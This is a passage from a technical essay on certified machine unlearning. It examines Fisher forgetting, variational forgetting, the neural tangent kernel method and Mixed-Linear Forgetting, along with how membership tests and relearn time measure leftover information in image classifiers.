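Here F is the diagonal Fisher information and ε is standard normal noise. The noise has to hide the whole distance between the original and retrained weights, not just the error left by a Newton step. In the four-number example, that distance is 2, and enough noise to hide it would ruin the model. The Newton step needs no noise in that example. Fisher forgetting therefore works well only if training with and without the forget set gives nearly the same weights, or if the weights differ mostly in flat directions.

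The noise is selective because F is computed on the retain set. Suppose the forget set is a tenth of the data, and a weight has a Fisher information of 100 on those images and 0.01 on the rest. On the retain set F is 0.01, so the weight gets a lot of noise. If F were averaged over all the data, it would be about 10, and the noise would be between five and six times smaller. The paper's formula for F averages over all the data, but elsewhere the text restricts it to the retain set, as the method requires. In a small network that had to forget the digit 5, the filters specific to 5s received a lot of noise, while other filters were almost unchanged.

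The appendix replaces the derived F^(−1/4) with F^(−1/2), which worked better, but gives no reason for the improvement. With F^(−1/2), a weight with curvature 1 gets ten times as much noise as a weight with curvature 100, rather than about three times as much. One possible reason is that the error is larger in some directions than in others. If its variance is proportional to 1/F, the rule ΣBΣ = λΣ_h gives F^(−1/2). That seems plausible because the loss only weakly constrains weights along flat directions, so two training runs can easily drift apart there.

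Research on memorization gives some support for adding noise in flat directions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, which a network could learn only by memorizing them. They then kept only the directions with the highest Fisher information in a single layer. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on real images, while the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, so the two could not be separated. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this method does not let a network forget chosen examples. Noise in flat directions will probably also damage memorized examples in the retain set, because each contributes little to the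 average used to compute F.

Better approximations of the curvature can make the shift usable again. Golatkar and colleagues mention one, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), but don't use it. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a Hessian with a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have two million entries in total.

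In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models. They fine-tuned models on questions about fictitious authors, then used a single Newton-type step to remove some of the authors. When they varied the curvature estimate in a small model, K-FAC did much better than a diagonal estimate, which matched the retrained model's outputs only by considerably weakening the model's other abilities. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one on the forgotten 10% of authors (p = 0.85). But the test measures only how strongly the models prefer correct answers to similar wrong ones, and the unlearned model sometimes just repeated a name where the retrained model gave a fluent but wrong answer. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

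### Variational forgetting

The Fisher information describes the loss at one point, so it can be misleading if the loss changes sharply nearby. Variational forgetting instead finds the noise by trial. It adds as much noise as it can in every direction without raising the loss on the retain set too much, by minimising

E[ L_r(w + n) ] − λ log |Σ|

where the noise n has covariance Σ, and the determinant |Σ| grows as the noise spreads out. In practice, one writes the noise as random draws multiplied by adjustable scales and tunes the scales by gradient descent.

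If a weight w has the value 0 and its loss is w⁴, the curvature there is zero, so a formula based on curvature alone would add infinite noise. The variational objective also accounts for how steeply the loss rises farther from 0. With noise of variance v, the average loss is 3v², so the objective is 3v² − λ log v. At λ = 0.06, this is smallest when v = 0.1.

On a quadratic loss with curvature c, the objective is ½cv − λ log v, which is smallest at v = 2λ/c. The standard deviation is therefore proportional to c^(−1/2), the same power that worked better for Fisher forgetting. The noise in each weight then adds exactly λ to the loss. Golatkar and colleagues set λ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both variants in their deep-network experiments, so the noise in a million weights would add 0.5 to the loss.

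Like Fisher forgetting, variational forgetting starts from the original weights and omits the shift, because it has no estimate of where the retrained weights are. To measure how much information may remain, the researchers apply the same procedure to the original and the retrained network and compute the KL divergence between the resulting Gaussians. The derivation assumed that both networks get the same noise, but each network's noise depends on its own weights, so they use the general formula for Gaussians with different covariances. They also compute the divergence for a single random seed, although the local forgetting bound requires an average over seeds.

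### When one Newton step is not enough

On a quadratic loss, the Newton step is exact however much data the operator removes. On other losses, the curvature changes as the weights move, and the result depends on the size and make-up of the forget set. Take the one-weight logistic model that served earlier to explain the Fisher information. Trained on eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers, it ends at 1.386, a probability of 80%. Forgetting some of the "yes" answers gives:

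| "Yes" answers forgotten | Retrained weight | After one Newton step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.253 | 1.247 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 0.851 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.489 | 0.489 |

Forgetting six answers instead of three makes the error about seven times as large. When six are forgotten, a second Newton step brings the weight to 0.020. A large forget set causes less error when it resembles the rest of the data. For example, forgetting four "yes" answers and one "no" keeps the proportions the same, so the retrained weight is still 1.386, and the Newton step correctly leaves it there.

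Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, examined unlearning when the retain set differs systematically from the original data, as happens when deletion requests come mainly from one group of users or concern one kind of data. On CIFAR-10, an existing method that takes one Newton step and adds noise scored 9.3 points below the retrained network on F1, a measure of accuracy. Their own method, which takes several steps, each limited to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable, scored 3.2 points below. Guo and Cao note that the retrained networks also differed between the two comparisons, which may explain part of the gap. The problem matters for *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* because one of its main tasks is to forget an entire class, which makes the forget set extremely biased.

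Errors can also build up over many requests. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, when deletions eventually remove a fixed share of the data, some requests can need two or three Newton steps to reach the intended accuracy, depending on how strict the standard is.

The Newton step can be too long in very flat directions. With a curvature of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.01, it moves the weights by 10, probably far outside the region where the loss is roughly quadratic. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) describes Hessians that are unstable or singular (having no inverse) as common in deep learning. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature. A damping of 0.1 cuts the step from 10 to about 0.1. But damping also shortens correct steps. In the four-number example, a damping of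 1 gives 4 − 6/(3 + 1) = 2.5 instead of 2.

### Stability, pre-training and local convexity

Fisher and variational forgetting depend even more on stable training, because noise alone has to hide any difference between the two networks. Deep networks trained from scratch may not be stable enough. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which studies the effects of small changes to a network's initial weights, describes training as highly sensitive to its starting conditions. It also cites earlier findings that training stabilizes after an early phase.

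Pre-training helps because both networks start from the pre-trained weights. Golatkar and colleagues pre-train on a separate set of 100 celebrities' faces or on CIFAR-100, then fine-tune on the data they may have to forget, using a learning rate ten times lower. Scrubbing then cannot remove information about the pre-training data, so this approach may suit an operator who pre-trains on a public collection from which nobody will ask to be removed, but not one who pre-trains on personal photographs.

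Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) built this division into the network's design in a later paper, *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*. They train one set of weights on "core" data that never has to be forgotten, and a second set on users' data. The second set enters the model linearly and has a squared-error loss, so the loss really is quadratic and the Newton step is the right one. The Hessian is still too large to store, so they find the step by minimising ½vᵀBv − gᵀv, where g is the gradient on the retain set. For the four numbers this is 1.5v² − 6v, which is smallest at v = 2, the step calculated above. Two or three passes over the data were enough, compared with 50 for retraining. Setting all the user weights to zero removes every user's data at once. But they still call removing information directly from strongly non-convex networks an unsolved problem.

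The remaining assumption is that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, around the two networks. Golatkar and colleagues tested this by calculating the retain set's loss along the straight line between the original and the retrained network. The curve was convex and almost flat, so noise can hide the difference in at least one direction without raising the loss much. This supports the method, but it tests only one line in a space with perhaps a million dimensions. The function x² − y², for example, is convex along the x-axis but curves downward along the y-axis. Finding this line also required the retrained network, which an operator wouldn't have. The diagonal Fisher information can only describe the noise one weight at a time, so it may miss a flat direction that combines many weights.

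### Does the method need the original data?

Golatkar and colleagues state in their abstract that scrubbing does not require access to the original training data, but this holds only if the operator saved suitable quantities before the data became unavailable. The Newton step uses the gradient and Hessian on the retain set, Fisher forgetting uses its Fisher information, and variational forgetting uses its loss.

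The retain set's gradient and Hessian, which the Newton step needs, can be found by subtraction. At the minimum of the loss on all the data, the total gradient is zero, so the retain set's gradient is minus the forget set's. The retain set's Hessian is the full Hessian minus the forget set's. (The paper's formula for this has the retain set's Hessian on both sides, evidently a misprint.) In the four-number example, suppose the operator has saved the full curvature of 4 and is asked to forget the 10. At w = 4, that number has a gradient of 4 − 10 = −6 and a curvature of 1. The retained gradient is therefore 6 and the retained curvature is 4 − 1 = 3, so the step again gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, without using the 1, the 2 or the 3. This resembles Cao and Yang's method of subtracting a record from stored sums. Using the saved curvature without subtracting would give 4 − 6/4 = 2.5 instead of 2, but this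 error shrinks as the forget set becomes a smaller part of the data.

The shortcut fails if training stopped before the minimum. At the early-stopped weight of 3.46, the negative of the gradient on the 10 is 6.54, but the true gradient on the other three numbers is 4.38. The operator can correct this by also saving the final gradient on all the data, which takes only one number per weight. Saving the full Hessian of a deep network is impossible, but the diagonal Fisher information also takes only one number per weight, and the same subtraction works if the operator keeps track of how many examples went into each average. Fisher forgetting can therefore work without the original data if the operator saved these values in advance.

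Variational forgetting is harder to run without the data, because it evaluates the retain set's loss at many noisy weights. An operator could replace the loss with a saved quadratic approximation, but would then lose the method's main advantage over the Fisher formula. Saved quantities also describe the loss at the original weights, which scrubbing changes. For a second request, the operator must either recompute them from the data or assume that the curvature has barely changed.

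The calculation takes time even when the data is available. McKinney and colleagues needed about as long to fit their most accurate curvature estimate as to retrain on the fine-tuning data. Using plain K-FAC or a smaller sample of the retain set was faster, and once they had the estimate, further requests took little compute.

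## What the scrubbing experiments showed

Golatkar and colleagues tested scrubbing on a toy problem small enough that they could measure the divergence directly, and then on two image-recognition networks. Scrubbing worked almost perfectly on the toy problem and much less well on the networks. The same researchers published two more methods over the next two years, partly to address the first method's weaknesses.

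### A toy problem

The toy problem is a logistic regression with two classes of points. One class consists of two clusters, and the model has to forget one of them. The researchers trained the model with SGD, using batches of 10 points and random starting weights, and stopped after 10 epochs. They repeated the training 100 times with different seeds to estimate the distributions of weights produced by training on all the data and by training on the retain set.

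After scrubbing, the two distributions overlapped almost completely, and less than 1 nat of information about the forgotten cluster remained. The range of possible boundaries between the classes also matched the range produced by retraining. The theory assumes a quadratic loss and gradient flow. Logistic regression trained with SGD meets neither assumption, so the result suggests that a little noise can compensate for moderate violations of them.

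However, this experiment used the full procedure (the time-dependent shift followed by noise), while the experiments on deep networks used only noise. The toy result is therefore good evidence for the theory behind the shift, but hardly any for Fisher forgetting.

### Faces and small photographs

For the deep networks, the researchers used CIFAR-10 and their own dataset, Lacuna-10, named after the memory-erasing company in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. Lacuna-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten celebrities, with at least 400 training images and 100 test images of each. One network was a shortened All-CNN, which consists almost entirely of convolutional layers. The other was a ResNet-18, a common image network, with half the usual filters and without its last block. The researchers pre-trained both networks, as the stability assumption requires.

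The forget set was either one whole class or 100 images from it. The researchers ran each experiment with three seeds and compared scrubbing with retraining and with several simple baselines:

- Fine-tuning trains the original network for ten more epochs on the retain set and relies on catastrophic forgetting.
- The random-label baseline gives the forgotten images random labels and continues training on all the data.
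- Hiding removes the class's score from the output.

They also tried a negative-gradient baseline, which raises the loss on the forget set.

Before any forgetting, All-CNN classified every training image correctly. Its test error was 10.2% on Lacuna-10 and 14.4% on CIFAR-10. The table compares All-CNN after retraining and after Fisher forgetting.

| Forget set | Forget-set error, retrained | Forget-set error, Fisher | Retain-set error, Fisher | Test error, retrained | Test error, Fisher |
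|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Lacuna-10 images | 15.3% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| One Lacuna-10 class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% | 18.4% | 21.0% |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 19.3% | 23.3% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 100% | 100% | 2.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% |

The retrained networks made no errors on the retain set, so a perfect method would also have an error of zero there.

On the 100 faces, Fisher forgetting got about halfway to the target error on the forget set, but it also raised the error on the retain set to 4.8%. The scrubbed network misclassified about 8 of the faces it should have forgotten and at least 187 of the 3,900 or more it should have kept. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images, Fisher forgetting came closer to the target, but the error on the retain set rose to 8.0%.

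Variational forgetting did about as well as Fisher forgetting on the 100 faces with All-CNN. After variational forgetting, however, the ResNet misclassified 3.0% of the forgotten faces and 11.7% of the retained ones, so the noise did more damage to the retained faces. A low error on the forgotten faces doesn't prove that the network still holds information about them, but one would not expect this result from selective forgetting.

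Forgetting a whole class worked better than forgetting 100 faces of one person. A network that has never seen a class gets all of that class's test images wrong, which adds 10 percentage points to the test error when there are ten classes of equal size. On the other nine people, the retrained network's error is therefore about 9.3%, and the scrubbed network's is about 12.2%. Whole classes are probably easier to forget because some weights are used for only one class, so adding noise to them has little effect on the other classes. The 100 faces share a class with about 300 other photographs of the same person, and the network probably uses much the same weights to recognise them all.

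By error rate alone, some simple baselines look as good as scrubbing or better. The random-labels baseline raised the error on the 100 faces to 6.0%, close to that of Fisher forgetting, with an error of only 0.1% on the retain set and 12.0% on the test set. When the task was to forget a whole person, its error was 90.2% on the forget set and zero on the retain set.

With hiding, the network misclassified all 100 faces, but also every other picture of the same person, because it could no longer output that person's identity. Fine-tuning had little effect. After ten epochs of training on nine people, All-CNN still recognised every training photograph of the tenth.

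### Relearn time

The case for scrubbing therefore depends on other readout functions, especially relearn time. To measure it, the researchers trained each network again on the full dataset, including the forget set, for up to 50 epochs and recorded the first epoch in which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. If a network relearns the forgotten images much faster than the retrained network learns them for the first time, it has probably kept some information about them.

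All the baselines relearned the forget set quickly, including random labels and the negative gradient, even though their errors had looked good. The networks scrubbed with Fisher or variational forgetting took longer, closer to the time the retrained network needed. The ResNet experiments gave a similar result. These relearn times are the paper's best evidence that scrubbing changed the weights in a way the baselines did not.

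Noise can slow relearning either by removing information about the forget set or by damaging features that the network needs for every image, so slow relearning is not conclusive evidence of selective forgetting. The scrubbed networks made errors on the retain set, so they had clearly suffered some general damage. A network with random weights would also take a long time to learn the forget set, but mainly because it would first have to learn to recognise faces.

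Golatkar and colleagues describe slow relearning as ideal. By their Definition 1, however, the scrubbed network's relearn time should match that of the retrained network after S₀. A longer time would also let an observer tell the two networks apart.

### The Streisand effect

A bad forgetting procedure can make the forgotten examples easier to find, much as Barbra Streisand's attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

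The researchers looked for this effect in the entropy of the network's output, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 nats if every class gets a probability of 10%, and about 0.08 nats if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest. The original network was very confident about all its training images, including the forget set, while the retrained network was less confident about the forget set.

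After training with random labels, the entropies of the forgotten images were concentrated around the level of pure guessing. An attacker who has 1,000 photographs and knows that an operator has deleted 100 of them can identify those 100 if the network's predictions are almost maximally uncertain for exactly that many. A network that had never seen those photographs would usually give some labels higher probability than others, correctly or not. Fisher and variational forgetting produced entropies closer to those of the retrained network.

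For the same reason, Golatkar and colleagues reject a 2019 patent application's definition of forgetting, which relies on changes in the loss. An operator can always raise the loss on an example, but the example stands out if its loss is higher than it would be in a network retrained without it.

### What the information bound allows

Errors, relearn time and entropy each test for one kind of trace. The information bound is supposed to cover every possible readout function, including those nobody has thought of. These are its values for All-CNN:

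| Forget set | Fisher forgetting (nats) | Variational forgetting (nats) | Fisher, per forgotten image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Lacuna-10 images | 3,300 | 3,000 | 33 |
| One Lacuna-10 class | 13,200 | 12,000 | 33 |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 33,400 | 21,600 | 334 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 458,100 | 371,500 | 92 |

The last column shows the Fisher bound divided by the number of forgotten images, which is 404 for the Lacuna-10 class and 5,000 for the CIFAR-10 class. The ResNet's bounds were similar, ranging from 2,600 nats for the 100 faces to about 235,000 for the CIFAR-10 class. The researchers also varied the size of the forget set from a single image to a whole class. With λ fixed, the bound rose with the number of images. A larger λ reduced the bound but led to more errors on the retain set.

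To see what these numbers mean, imagine an attacker who receives a set of weights and has to guess whether they came from a scrubbed network or from the reference procedure, which never used the forget set. The attacker's advantage is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. *Privacy Risk for anisotropic Langevin dynamics using relative entropy bounds* (2023) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit this advantage:

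advantage ≤ √(KL / 2)

A divergence of 1 nat allows an advantage of up to 0.71, so an attacker can be right up to 85% of the time if both kinds of network are equally likely. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the best attacker at 1 nat is right 76% of the time. Even the toy problem's result of "less than 1 nat" is therefore not strong protection by itself. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the attacker is right no more than 55% of the time only if the divergence is at most 0.02 nats.

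At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows an advantage of 1, which is no limit at all. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for larger values:

advantage ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

At 2 nats, this bound still limits the attacker to being right 96.5% of the time. At 3,300 nats, the attacker's guaranteed error rate is about 10⁻¹⁴³⁴, so in practice the bound allows perfect detection. It also allows the attacker to learn much more, since a separate yes-or-no answer about each of the 100 faces would take only 69 nats. The bound does rule out an exact copy of every image, because it allows only 33 nats per image, or about 48 bits, and the raw pixels of one image take up 24,576 bits.

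A large upper bound doesn't show that a large amount of information remains, as the earlier swapped-seeds example illustrates. The bound also covers an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and can simulate every possible training run. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest studying a realistic set of readout functions instead.

The noise itself may also produce large values, because its scale can differ between the original and the retrained network. A standard deviation of 1 in the original and 1.1 in the retrained network would add about 0.0085 nats per weight. In a network with a million weights, that comes to about 8,500 nats, even if the two networks had identical weights before the noise was added.

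Adding more noise is not a practical way to reduce the bound. If the whole bound came from the distance between the weights, reducing it from 3,300 nats to 1 would require about 57 times as much noise. On a quadratic loss, this would multiply the increase in loss caused by the noise by 3,300. Any part of the bound that comes from a difference in scale between the two networks' noise would not shrink if the operator scaled up both networks' noise together.

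The values are also uncertain. In the CIFAR-10 class experiment, the standard deviation was 172,200 nats, more than a third of the bound. According to the appendix, the researchers computed the bound with a single seed, but according to the caption of the results table, all its figures are averages over three seeds. In either case, computing the bound required the retrained network.

### The neural tangent kernel method

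In *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), Golatkar and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of Fisher forgetting to the large distance between the original and retrained weights. Noise large enough to hide that distance also erases information about the retain set.

A Newton step would shorten the distance, but it requires inverting the Hessian, which is impossible in a network with more weights than training examples. The weights of such a network can move in many directions without changing its output on any training example. The Hessian is zero in these directions, so it does not indicate where retraining would have ended. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) also reports that the Hessians of many trained networks have many zero eigenvalues.

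The 2020 method uses a linear approximation of the network near its pre-trained weights, w₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (w − w₀)

Here f₀ is the output of the pre-trained network. The approximation is reasonable if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. The neural tangent kernel, which gives the method its name, is a matrix of dot products between the gradients of different training images. Each entry measures how much a training step on one image changes the output on another.

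With a squared-error loss, this approximation gives exact formulas for where training ends with and without the forget set. The difference between the two is the shift:

h(w) = w + P · ∇f₀(D_f)ᵀ · M · V

The second factor contains the gradients of the forgotten images. P removes the part of these gradients that overlaps with the gradients of the retained images, so the shift doesn't change the approximate output on the retain set. V is the difference between the predictions that a model trained only on the retain set would make for the forgotten images and the actual labels of those images. M turns this difference into a distance.

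Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output is a on a retained example with label 1, and a + b on a forgotten example with label 3. Training on both examples ends at a = 1 and b = 2. Training on the retained example alone ends at a = 1 and b = 0, because the output on that example doesn't depend on b.

The forgotten example's gradient is (1, 1), and P reduces it to (0, 1). The retained example alone would lead to a prediction of 1 for the forgotten one, so V is 1 − 3 = −2, and M is 1. The shift therefore lowers b by 2, which is correct. A Newton step on the retain set would go nowhere, since the retained example already fits perfectly and its gradient is zero. (The paper's formula for V has the wrong sign on one term, which would raise b from 2 to 6 in this example.)

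Real training doesn't follow the linear approximation exactly, so the researchers made several adjustments. During fine-tuning, they used a strong penalty to keep the weights close to their pre-trained values. They calculated the gradients at the trained weights, which gave a better direction for the scrubbing shift, and lengthened the shift because the linear model usually underestimates how far SGD moves the weights. They also added Fisher noise to mask the remaining error.

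The experiments were much smaller than those of 2019. Each training set had 500 images, 100 from each of five classes, and the networks had to forget 25 images from one class. The researchers measured errors and relearn time, and also ran a membership attack, which used the entropy of the output to try to distinguish training images from test images. The new method's results fell within the range of the retrained networks on the readout functions, and this also held for a second architecture and a third dataset, TinyImageNet.

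Fisher forgetting could forget as much only with much higher errors on the retain and test sets. In the membership attack, it also showed signs of a Streisand effect, the problem its inventors had warned about a year earlier. The attack should classify forgotten images as training images as often as it does with a retrained network. A lower rate means that, judging by the network's outputs, the forgotten images look less like training images than truly unseen images do.

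The paper estimates that an attacker who sees only the network's outputs can learn much more about the forget set by querying the network with forgotten images than with other images. It describes as an open question whether an attacker with unlimited queries could learn as much as one who has the weights.

The main obstacle is the size of the kernel, which needs one row and one column for every combination of an image and a class. With 475 retained images and five classes, it has about 5.6 million entries. The full CIFAR-10 training set, with 50,000 images and ten classes, would need 250 billion entries, or about a terabyte at four bytes each. The researchers said that the method could not yet be used in production. In their next paper, they added that the linear approximation was not good enough to remove all the information.

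### Training a network so that it can forget

The 2020 method trains an ordinary network and then approximates it with a linear one. Mixed-Linear Forgetting, which Golatkar and colleagues introduced in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, trains the linear approximation itself. The model is

f(x) = f_core(x) + ∇f_core(x) · w_user

The core weights stay fixed while the user weights train, so forgetting only requires changing the user weights. The model is linear in the user weights but still non-linear in the image, because f_core and its gradient are both non-linear functions of the image. Noise only has to mask the error in the approximate Newton step.

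This made much larger experiments possible. The researchers used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and trained the user weights on six datasets, including collections of dog breeds, birds and aircraft. The test error was comparable to an ordinary fine-tuned network's and lower than that of a network with only the last layer trained.

The researchers then deleted 10% of the user data in ten requests of 1% each. After Mixed-Linear Forgetting, the model had about the same errors, relearn time and outputs as a model retrained without the deleted data, and a membership attack gave about the same results on both. Fisher forgetting did not match the retrained model, especially in relearn time. Mixed-Linear Forgetting also worked when the researchers removed an entire class. They report that it was at least 16 times as fast as retraining, since each request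 needed two or three passes over the data instead of 50.

The paper also proves a bound on the information that remains after any number of equal requests, as long as at least half the data is left:

I ≤ [γ^τ · c₀ · (c₁r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²)] / [1 − (1 + α)γ^τ]

In this formula, τ is the number of SGD steps per request, r is the share of the data in each request, σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of user weights, and B is the batch size. The other constants depend on the loss and the training procedure. Unlike the 2019 bound, this one doesn't require a retrained model, but the operator has to know or estimate those constants.

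More steps reduce γ^τ at a rate that depends on the curvature, because γ = 1 − μ²/β², where μ and β are lower and upper limits on the curvature. Reducing γ^τ to one in a million takes about 138,000 steps if μ is a hundredth of β, and about 1,400 if μ is a tenth of β. A stronger penalty on large weights raises μ, which makes forgetting easier, but the researchers found that too strong a penalty reduces accuracy. More steps don't reduce the second term, which comes from the randomness of SGD and shrinks only with larger batches or more noise.

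An operator has to plan for this before training. The core data must exclude anything users might withdraw and still be good enough to support the task. For aircraft, using ImageNet alone as core data gave worse accuracy and worse forgetting than adding 30% of the aircraft images, but the operator could then never delete those images. The network also needed a different activation function, because a standard ResNet-50 in linear form did only slightly better than a network with a newly trained last layer. Each deletion request still requires access to the retained data.

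### What the methods left unsolved

None of the three methods gives a small bound on the information remaining in an ordinary deep network without retraining. The methods from 2019 and 2020 work on networks trained in a fairly standard way, but computing their bounds requires the retrained weights. Mixed-Linear Forgetting avoids this requirement, but the operator has to train a different kind of network.

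Some later work continued in that direction. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023), whose co-authors include Golatkar and Soatto, linearizes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and removes data by discarding separately trained components. Its accuracy depends on the point around which the network is linearized, which can only be found by experiment, and running the linear version can take up to twice as much computation as running the original. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the mixed-linear model to apply its own unlearning method to neural networks.

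Researchers now use Fisher forgetting and the neural tangent kernel method mainly as baselines. *The Unseen Threat*, for instance, runs both with their original code in its independent tests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes non-convex losses as a key barrier to certified unlearning. The approaches it lists include approximate Newton steps, gradient descent with added noise, updates to only the most important weights, and mixed-linear approximations.

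## Whether information remains after a model seems to forget

To look for leftover information, researchers who independently test Fisher forgetting and other methods check whether a network still treats the forgotten images as training data, train a small classifier on its internal features, or time how quickly it relearns them. Each of these is a readout function in the sense of Definition 1, so a result means little without the same measurement on a retrained network.

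### Membership tests

Membership tests, or membership inference attacks, exploit a network's greater confidence about images it trained on. For *The Unseen Threat*, researchers at JPMorganChase trained a classifier to distinguish retained images, which the network had seen, from test images, which it had not, using the probability the network gave to each image's correct label. They then applied the classifier to the forgotten images.

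Fisher forgetting and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) method were both tested with the original settings. A ResNet-18 was trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 200 from each of five classes, and then had to forget 100 of the 200 airplane images. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Network | Error on forgotten images | Error on retained images | Test error | Forgotten images judged unseen | Relearn time (epochs) |
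|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 4.7% | – |
| Retrained | 8.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 27.0% | 3.3 |
| Fisher forgetting | 12.7% | 7.3% | 11.2% | 47.3% | 3.0 |
| NTK method | 7.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 4.7 |

The target is the retrained network's score of 27.0%, the share of the forgotten images that the test failed to recognise. Fisher forgetting scored 47.3%, overshooting the target by 20 points, which agrees with the Streisand effect that Golatkar and colleagues found in 2020. The NTK method fell 11 points short of the target, so its forgotten images still looked too much like training data.

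The target is far below 100% because a network is also confident about most new pictures of a familiar class, and the test misclassifies those as training images. In a second experiment, on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the retrained network's figure was 22.5%.

The small experiment has a flaw. The researchers pre-trained the network on all of CIFAR-10, which includes the experiment's 1,000 images. The "retrained" network had therefore seen the forgotten airplanes in pre-training, though not in fine-tuning. It is a fair control for what fine-tuning added, but it can't stand in for a network that never saw the images.

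The same flaw may help explain why Fisher forgetting worked poorly when the forget set was the whole airplane class. The Fisher network misclassified only 14% of airplanes, while the retrained network misclassified all of them. In the 2019 experiments, Fisher forgetting had produced an error of 100% on whole classes, but Golatkar and colleagues had pre-trained on other images, whereas this network had already learned airplanes from the full dataset. The noise settings may also have been wrong for the new network. With the NTK method, the network misclassified every airplane, but its accuracy on the other four classes fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing.

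Membership tests also raise false alarms. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, ran six attacks on networks retrained without a random 5% or 10% of the data, so any result that identified those images as training data was wrong. On a vision transformer trained without 10% of CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, the RMIA attack misclassified 85% of the omitted images as training images. LiRA, which compares a network's outputs on an image with those of other networks trained for the purpose, misclassified 16%. A positive result is therefore evidence of remaining information only if the test flags the forgotten images clearly more often in the unlearned network than in a retrained one. A negative result means that the attack used failed.

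### Why averages are too kind

Suppose an attacker must tell 100 forgotten images from 100 that the network never saw. Unlearning worked perfectly on 90 of the forgotten images and failed completely on the other ten. The attacker identifies those ten with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, so on average gets 10 + 45 + 50 = 105 out of 200 right, or 52.5%. This average alone makes the attack look close to chance, even though ten images have no protection. A more informative measure would be the share of forgotten images that an attacker can identify with almost no false alarms, which is 10% here.

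Using one threshold for all images causes a related problem. A network might give the correct label of an ordinary airplane picture a probability of 0.99 whether or not it trained on the picture. It might give the correct label of an odd picture 0.6 if it trained on it and 0.1 if it didn't. A test that counts only images above 0.8 as "seen" would classify the odd picture as "unseen" in both cases, while a threshold of 0.35 for that picture would distinguish them. To find such thresholds, an attacker trains other networks with and without the picture, which takes a lot of computation.

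Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* that attacks fitted to each example are stronger than attacks that treat all examples alike, and that the usual evaluations therefore overstate how much protection unlearning gives. The membership test in *The Unseen Threat* treats all examples alike. Its result for Fisher forgetting can show a mismatch with retraining, but even a perfect match would not have shown that every image was safe.

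The same paper compares individual predictions in another experiment. In one comparison, the Fisher network and the retrained network gave different answers on 14 of the 100 forgotten airplanes, although they misclassified similar numbers of them (9 and 13, respectively). The original, unscrubbed network differed from the retrained one on 13. By this measure, scrubbing hadn't brought the predictions any closer to those of the retrained network. However, two networks retrained with different seeds would also disagree on some images, and the comparison doesn't include a second retrained network, so it's unclear how many.

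### Slightly altered images

A network may fail on a forgotten image but recognise a slightly altered copy of it. *The Unseen Threat* calls this residual knowledge and measures it as a ratio. The researchers add random noise to a forgotten image 100 times and count how often the unlearned network still gives the correct label. They divide that count by the retrained network's count on the same copies. If the unlearned network is right 80 times and the retrained one 50 times, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned network has kept some information about the image.

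The largest noise had a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see. At that level, the retrained network recognised 69% of the altered airplanes, the NTK network 79%, and the Fisher network 53%. For the NTK network, the ratio was above 1 for 48 of the 100 images.

Fisher forgetting therefore shows little residual knowledge in this test, except perhaps at the smallest alterations, where the network it produced was correct slightly more often than the retrained network. But this is weak evidence of selective forgetting, because noise in the weights could easily make a network more fragile on every kind of image. Pre-training the control on the airplanes also lowers the ratio, because the control will then classify more altered copies correctly.

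The paper also argues that some disagreement on altered images is inevitable even when unlearning is formally certified. The proof assumes that the two networks agree on at most half of all possible inputs, a strong assumption about networks that are supposed to be nearly the same. By Lemma 1, though, the networks' answers on these images can't distinguish the two procedures if the distributions over weights match exactly.

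### Comparing groups of images

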